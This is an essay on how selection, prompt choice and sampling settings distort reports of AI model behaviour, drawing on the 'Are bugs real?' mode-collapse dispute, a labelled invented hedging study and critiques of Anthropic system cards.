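The replies to "Are bugs real?" led to a dispute about hand-picked examples. In November 2022, *Mysteries of mode collapse* showed several replies from text-davinci-002 at temperature 1, all saying that the question has no single answer. The post described the replies as very similar but didn't say how many samples Janus, its author, had read.

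One commenter looked up the model's probabilities for the first word of the reply:

| First word | Probability | Usual continuation |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 38% | Bugs are real |
| "There" | 36% | There is no simple answer |
| "B" (the start of "Bugs") | 12% | Bugs are real |

About half the draws at temperature 1 would therefore give a direct answer, and only a little over a third would give the evasive one. With greedy decoding, the model said that bugs are real every time. The commenter thought it was misleading to present the model as always denying that there is a definite answer, but didn't think this was critical to the post's argument.

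Another reader repeated the check and got the same result. From the post, this reader had estimated that the model gave the evasive answer about 90% of the time, and suggested adding the 36% figure to the post. The reader still considered 36% very high for such a silly answer, but thought the difference between 36% and 90% mattered when judging how reliably the model made this embarrassing mistake.

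| Basis for the impression | Share of evasive replies |
|---|---|
| The reader's guess from the post | About 90% |
| First-word probabilities at temperature 1 | About 36% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% |

To get a gallery with 90% evasive replies from a model that gives them 36% of the time, a curator would have to keep evasive replies at about 16 times the rate of the others. That doesn't prove Janus selected so strongly. The wording or layout of the prompt may have differed slightly, and the post's chart for a similar question showed a probability of more than 50% for a reply beginning "There is no". The chart was a better guide to the frequency than the examples. One person's mistaken guess can't show how most readers understood the post, but it does show that examples can leave a strong impression even when better evidence is on the same page.

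Greedy decoding would have misled readers in the other direction. "Yes" was only 1.08 times as likely as "There", so a very small change in the scores could have swapped them. For a variation of the question, Janus got the evasive answer at temperature 0. A researcher who ran only one version, once, at that setting would have thought that the model always or never answers directly, depending on the version.

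Janus and the commenter also classified the replies differently. Janus took them as refusals to give a definite answer. The commenter quoted a typical reply in which the model said there was no simple answer, then went through two meanings of the question and answered yes to both. The commenter read this as saying that it's complicated but bugs are real, which they considered a mediocre answer but not a false one. The figure of 36% has no precise meaning until it's decided whether such replies count as evasive.

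A defender of curation could reply that the problem was easy to fix. Checking the first-word probabilities takes a single request to the model, and one added sentence would have corrected the reader's impression without removing the examples. The post's other findings, such as the model's return to the same conclusion after Janus edited its reply, don't depend on whether the evasive answer came up 36% or 90% of the time. But another concern in the exchange was that such examples create a general feeling against a model, which readers may remember longer than the explicit argument.

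### Taste and expectations

A curator who expects a certain behaviour will probably notice it more and keep it more often. If 30% of outputs show the behaviour, and the curator keeps 20% of those but only 5% of the rest, 63% of the selected outputs will show it. The curator may still believe they chose the most interesting texts.

Expectations also affect how people explain what they have read. Janus admits that the model's repetitive answers strengthened the mistaken belief that OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, because that seemed a satisfying explanation. In the months before the correction, Janus discussed the model's odd behaviour with dozens of people, and none contradicted the assumption.

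First impressions can be unreliable even when the reader has no theory to defend. A commenter on the 2023 post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* wrote that GPT-4 still tended to fall into rhyming couplets, but less persistently than the earlier ChatGPT, and later withdrew this favourable view. OpenAI's updates might have made the model worse, or the general improvement in quality might have impressed the commenter too much at first. A saved set of draws from the first week would have allowed a fair comparison with later outputs.

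Taste enters every study of a model's behaviour, including those that count outputs rather than select them by hand. Somebody has to decide that flattery is worth counting and which sentences qualify. But when the rule is written down, other people can apply it and disagree with it. Curators can get some of the same benefit by keeping every output they read, so that someone with different expectations can make a second selection. If both selections give a similar impression, the first curator's taste probably had little effect on it.

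### Selected prompts

Publishing every output doesn't remove selection if somebody chose the prompt for its results. Suppose the rate of good poems varies evenly between 0 and 100% across prompts. A writer who tries 20 prompts and can tell which is best will, on average, get good poems from that prompt 95% of the time. Four unselected poems from it would make the model look excellent, even though only 50% of its poems are good on average across all prompts.

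The same problem affects claims about faults. Janus retold an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, about a GPT model that the company had accidentally trained too hard to write positive text. Whatever the prompt, the model ended up describing a wedding party. In at least one case, it dropped the story it was writing and started an unrelated one about a wedding. But Janus notes that the team had tested only prompts from a collection of fiction. A story can easily turn into a wedding, so the anecdote doesn't show what the model would have done with a legal question.

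The commenter who looked up the probabilities also tried other wordings of the question about bugs. Asking for a clear and concise answer raised the share of direct answers from about 50% to more than 95%. Asking for a frank answer raised it only to about 55%. Someone who wanted to defend the model could have published the prompt asking for a clear and concise answer, with every draw, and accurately called the result uncurated.

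Counting doesn't avoid this difficulty, since a measured rate also applies only to the prompts in the study. Many real users also rephrase a request until they get what they want. A well-tuned prompt may therefore be a fair guide to what an experienced user can get from a model, even if newcomers would often get different results.

### Temperature one and the user's settings

A gallery of temperature-one outputs, like a rate measured at temperature one, may not match what a product's users see if the product uses different sampling settings. Someone using text-davinci-002 with greedy decoding would never have seen the evasive answer to the exact question the commenter tested. The 36% figure, though correct at temperature one, would not have described what that user saw.

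This is an objection to using the wrong draws. Curation doesn't require temperature 1, so a writer who wants to show what a product's users can expect could select from draws made in the product. The selection formula would still apply, with the product's distribution in place of $P$.

When the subject is the model, it still makes sense to select from outputs sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, because a reader who sees a strange text then has to account for the prompt and the curator's choices, but not the sampler.

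## Running and reporting a study of typical behaviour

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often an AI assistant hedges on plain factual questions, such as which city is the capital of Australia. The researcher asks 40 questions 25 times each, and the assistant hedges in 220 of the 1,000 replies. This study and its results are invented, but a researcher would follow the same steps to measure refusals or flattery.

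### The claim and the questions

It helps to start by writing the sentence the researcher hopes to publish, with a blank for the number. Here it might be: "When developers call this model directly, with no system prompt and the default reasoning setting, it expresses doubt in __% of its replies to factual questions in English that have one undisputed answer." A system prompt is standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Companies usually add their own system prompts to their apps, so this sentence doesn't cover how the model behaves in those apps.

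The sentence is about factual questions in general, so the 40 have to come from a larger collection. The researcher gathers 2,000 questions from published quizzes, asks two people to strike out any with a disputed or changing answer, and picks 40 of the rest at random. Someone who has already noticed the assistant hedging about medieval dates would probably write too many questions about them, so the researcher doesn't write the 40 by hand, though that would be faster. Even with a random choice, the result applies only to questions like those in the quizzes, and real users may well ask harder ones.

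The researcher then writes a rule for labelling replies. A reply counts as hedged if it includes words of doubt about the answer or advice to check elsewhere. "Canberra, I believe" is hedged, but "About 8,849 metres" isn't, because rounding isn't doubt. Refusals and cut-off replies get their own labels and still count towards the total. The researcher tries the rule on 100 replies to other questions from the collection, amends it, and discards those replies. A second label records whether the answer was right, since hedging a wrong answer is arguably good.

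### Version, instructions and reasoning

*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) identifies the tested version of GPT-5 by its date, 2025-08-07. Some newer model names have no date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the default version as "gpt-6-astra", and Anthropic's *Migration guide* describes "claude-opus-5" as a fixed name with no date suffix. The researcher should therefore report the exact name and the dates of the first and last draws, so that readers can match the results to any change the company announces later.

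Default reasoning settings differ between models, even from the same company. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 reasons before it answers unless the developer turns this off, while Opus 4.8 does so only on request. A researcher who changed only the model name in their code would be comparing a model that reasons with one that doesn't, and might attribute any change in hedging to the new model rather than to the reasoning. Google's default level is "medium" for Gemini 3.8 Flash and "minimal" for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Effort levels with the same name aren't comparable either, because Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.

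Two other Claude settings can distort a count. The limit on output length covers the reasoning as well as the reply, so a limit that was more than enough for Opus 4.8 could cut off replies from Opus 5. Developers can also choose to have another model answer requests that Opus 5 refuses. With that option on, a study of refusals would count the other model's replies as Opus 5's.

The system prompt needs the same care. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on its own website in 2026, safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests, so a model's rate can change depending on whether those instructions are present. In the invented study the system prompt is empty, and the report says so. Anyone who runs the questions through a coding agent should also check for stray instruction files, because OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns developers that Astra can be sensitive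 to them.

### Which sampling settings companies still offer

Researchers can no longer choose the temperature on many of the best-known models. OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities whenever the model reasons, and two of its models always reason. Anthropic rejects any value other than the default on Opus 5. Google began ignoring these settings with Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google says the change applies to all later Gemini models and that future generations will return an error instead.

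| Company | Models | Can developers set temperature and top-p? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5 | No, other values cause an error |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No, the software ignores them |

These rules change quickly. For Gemini 3, Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* still allowed other temperatures but strongly recommended 1.0, warning that lower values could cause looping or worse performance. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Release Notes* barred developers only from setting temperature and top-p together on Claude Opus 4.1. Opus 5 is no longer Anthropic's latest model; the company's *Announcements* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 under November 2026. A researcher has to check the documentation for the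 exact model in the study.

Settings that the software ignores are more dangerous than settings that cause an error. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* confirms that the model ignores the temperature setting. Someone who compared temperatures 0 and 1 on this model would get no error message and find no difference, because both sets of replies would come from the same sampler. The result could easily be published as evidence that temperature doesn't matter.

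The hedging study can use a model with fixed settings because its claim is about what developers get. A claim about the model's unmodified distribution is harder to support, because outsiders can't tell whether the fixed sampler uses temperature 1 with no truncation unless the company says so. Moonshot AI locks the temperature on one of its Kimi models and fixes top-p at 0.95, so developers can only sample from that model with truncation. A researcher who needs the unmodified distribution can run an open model, or use one of OpenAI's models with reasoning off and limit the claim to replies without reasoning.

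The new rules also block some older methods. Without token probabilities, nobody can look up how likely a reply's first word was, as a commenter did for "Are bugs real?". Google has also stopped developers from writing the start of the model's reply, so they can't use these models to repeat the experiments in which Janus edited a reply and let the model continue.

Cunha and Macedo dealt with GPT-5's fixed temperature by repeating the task. They asked the model three times for 258 test cases covering 43 software requirements, and about 96% of the cases were valid each time. For 33 of the requirements, the number of valid cases was the same in all three runs. This is reasonable evidence that chance had little effect on the overall score, but it doesn't show how the model would do on other requirements. Cunha and Macedo repeated only this configuration because repeating every experiment would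 have cost too much.

### Drawing and labelling

Each of the 1,000 draws starts a new conversation, so that no reply can influence the next. On Gemini models each draw also needs its own request, because Google no longer supports the setting that returned several replies at once. The researcher goes through the full list of 40 questions 25 times, so that any change the company makes partway through affects every question about equally.

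The software saves the full text it sends, the full reply, the time and any error message. It may resend a request that failed because of a network fault, but never one that produced an empty reply or a refusal, because those are results.

A second language model labels all 1,000 replies, and two people label a random sample without seeing the model's labels. Suppose they find that the model catches 95% of hedges and wrongly flags 3% of other replies. A measured rate of 22% then corresponds to a true rate of about 21%. That correction is small compared with the uncertainty from the choice of questions, so there would be little point in paying people to label all 1,000.

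### The estimate

Treating the 1,000 replies as independent gives a 95% margin of about 2.6 points either side of 22%. That is far too narrow for a claim about factual questions in general. Averaging the 25 replies to each question gives 40 rates with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the margin becomes

$$1.96 \times \frac{0.25}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 0.077$$

or about 7.7 points, so the interval runs from roughly 14% to 30%. For this claim, the 1,000 replies are worth about as much as 110 replies to 110 different questions.

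Miller's variance formula shows what other designs would have achieved with the same assistant.

| Questions | Replies to each | Total replies | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 7.7 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 7.5 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.6 |

Spreading the same number of replies over 200 questions would have halved the margin of error, but five replies per question would give little idea of which questions prompt hedging.

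The standard deviation roughly indicates how unevenly the hedging is spread across questions. If the assistant hedged 22% of the time on every question, the 40 measured rates would differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. If it always hedged on some questions and never on the rest, the standard deviation would be about 0.41. A value of 0.25 could come from eight questions with a rate of 70% and 32 with a rate of 10%, in which case no question would have a rate near 22%. The report should therefore show all 40 rates, in a chart or a table, next to the overall figure.

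### A second sampler as a check

Suppose the model accepts a temperature setting and the main draws used temperature 1 without truncation. The researcher could then draw another 25 replies to each of the 40 questions at temperature 0.5, and might find that the rate falls by 7 points to 15%. If the per-question differences between the two rates have a standard deviation of 12 points, the margin of error on the fall is 3.7 points, so the fall is probably not due to chance.

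Because of this fall, a product running at 0.5 would hedge less than the headline figure suggests. The assistant isn't necessarily more certain of its facts at 0.5, since hedges may have more possible wordings than plain answers.

A third set with top-p of 0.9 would test how truncation affects hedging. If hedging dropped sharply, many of the hedges must have depended on words that truncation removes, and users of a product that uses truncation would rarely see them. If the rate stayed near 22%, the finding would also hold for those users. In either case, the researcher should report the result from the setting chosen in advance as the main figure and print the others beside it. On a model with a fixed sampler, a second reasoning level is a more useful check, since users can change the reasoning level.

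### Choosing which replies to print

Readers want to see what the hedges look like, so the report should include some replies. Two sets work best, each labelled with how the researcher chose it.

The first set is ten replies picked by random number from all 1,000. On average about two of them will hedge, but there is an 8% chance that none will and a 5% chance that at least half will, so the researcher should print the overall hedging rate of 22% beside the set. If none of the ten hedges, the researcher still has to print them, because drawing new sets until the mix looks right is a form of hand-selection.

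The second set is for interesting cases. The researcher reads all 220 hedging replies and chooses five by hand, with a caption such as "Five of 220 hedging replies, out of 1,000 replies in total. One researcher read all 220 and chose these to show different kinds of hedge. Unedited." The caption needs both totals because "five of 220" alone doesn't show how common hedging was. It should also mention any trimming and, if the researcher chose the prompt from several, how many they tried. If someone steered the text by choosing among continuations partway through, readers need to know how many steps there were and how many options there were at each step.

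Commentators can also warn readers about bias in their own selections. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a reader's list of passages from an Anthropic document, opens with a warning that "concerning" items appear more often in the list than in the original. Even without a figure for the difference, readers can see that they shouldn't use the list to judge how worrying the whole document is.

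### What Anthropic's system cards report

A system card is a document in which a company describes a new model's abilities, behaviour and risks. Anthropic's recent cards contain examples of good and poor reporting.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes one small drop in score as "within the margin of error", so readers know not to make much of it. Anthropic also reports testing the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that protect the public product, which makes clear that the results describe the model and may differ from what customers see.

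In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic writes that the model succeeded 39 times out of 40 when asked to cut loading times across every page of a web app. This count is more useful than "nearly always". If the 40 attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be 87% to 99.6%. But all 40 involved a single app, so the interval doesn't apply to web apps in general. Anthropic also gave no count for the older model it used as a comparison, writing only that the older model's improvements were smaller and changed the app's behaviour.

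Anthropic refers readers of its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview to the Opus 4.6 card for the detailed methods of its standard safety tests, and lists only what changed. This saves space, but anyone who wants to know how Anthropic ran a test has to read both cards.

The same card includes a good example of counting open-ended behaviour. Anthropic let two copies of a model talk to each other without a task, then sorted the conversations by how they ended. For Mythos Preview, 55% ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish. Exchanges of single emoji ended 66% of the conversations for Sonnet 4.6 and 57% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also printed excerpts from one Mythos Preview conversation, with a caption noting that it starts with the model's most common opening topic. Captions rarely include this information, which helps readers judge how typical an example is, though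 here it covers only the opening.

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic prints posts that Mythos Preview wrote as a bot in the company's internal chat, and calls them "favorite quotes". The label makes clear that the posts were hand-picked, but not how many they were picked from. The bot may also have filtered its posts before staff saw them. Its instructions were to reply when addressed or when it had something thoughtful or funny to add, and a footnote shows that it rated one of its jokes 8 out of 10 when deciding whether to post it. If it did this routinely, staff were choosing from posts the bot had already screened.

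### Saying "hi" to Claude Mythos Preview

The card describes what happens when a user repeatedly sends only the word "hi". Mythos Preview often responded with long serial stories. In one, eleven animals from a land called Hi-topia set out to confront a villain named Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. Anthropic prints four summaries of such conversations, all written by the model, and a short excerpt from the Hi-topia story.

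Anthropic writes that this was the first model whose responses it studied "at scale", but the section leaves out the number of conversations, the settings and how staff chose the examples. The printed stories are weak evidence for the general claims around them, such as the claim that the conversations were "each creative and unique". Two of the printed examples include a character named Doug, who is a prime number in one and a duck in the other. That may be a coincidence, but someone with all the transcripts could count how often the model reused a name or used a cast of animals.

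Anthropic also describes a common pattern in which the model remarked on the repetition for about seven turns, started something playful, and built on it for 50 to 100 turns before its replies shrank to an emoji or two. This claim about typical behaviour may well be right, since the staff had many conversations to read, but readers can't check it without knowing how many conversations followed the pattern.

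The comparison with older models is the weakest part. Anthropic describes those tests as "anecdotal one-off testing", in which Opus 4 listed fun facts about numbers and Opus 4.6 made musical parodies. Mythos Preview also gave fun facts, so a single conversation with it could have left the same impression as the one with Opus 4. These examples therefore can't show that the newer model is more inventive.

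In Anthropic's defence, the chapter is called "Impressions", but a sentence or two on how the summaries were produced and chosen would have made the section much more useful. An invented version might read: "We ran 200 conversations of up to 100 turns at default settings, and 140 included a continuing story. We chose these four summaries from the 140 for variety." Ten more summaries, picked at random, would have let readers judge how varied the stories were.

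### Signs of a weak report

Readers can check for most of these signs without seeing the data. None of them proves that a finding is wrong, but each is a reason to ask for more information before relying on the finding.

- The authors write "often" or "at scale" where a count belongs, or "never" after seeing no cases in a hundred draws.
- The margin is too small for the number of prompts. A margin of 2.6 points around 22%, from 40 prompts with 25 draws each, probably means that the authors treated all the draws as independent.
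- The authors give a temperature for a model that doesn't accept one.
- They write "default settings" without the model's exact name, the dates or the reasoning level.
- Every printed example shows the behaviour, and there is no rate. If 22% of replies hedge, ten random replies will all hedge about once in four million tries.
- The totals don't match. If the researcher sent 1,000 requests but labelled only 940 replies and found hedging in 22% of them, the rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 21% to 27%.
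- One model got hundreds of draws and the model it is compared with got one.
- The labelling rule appears only as a few examples, so a second person couldn't apply it.
- The outputs aren't available, even on request, so nobody else can pick ten at random.
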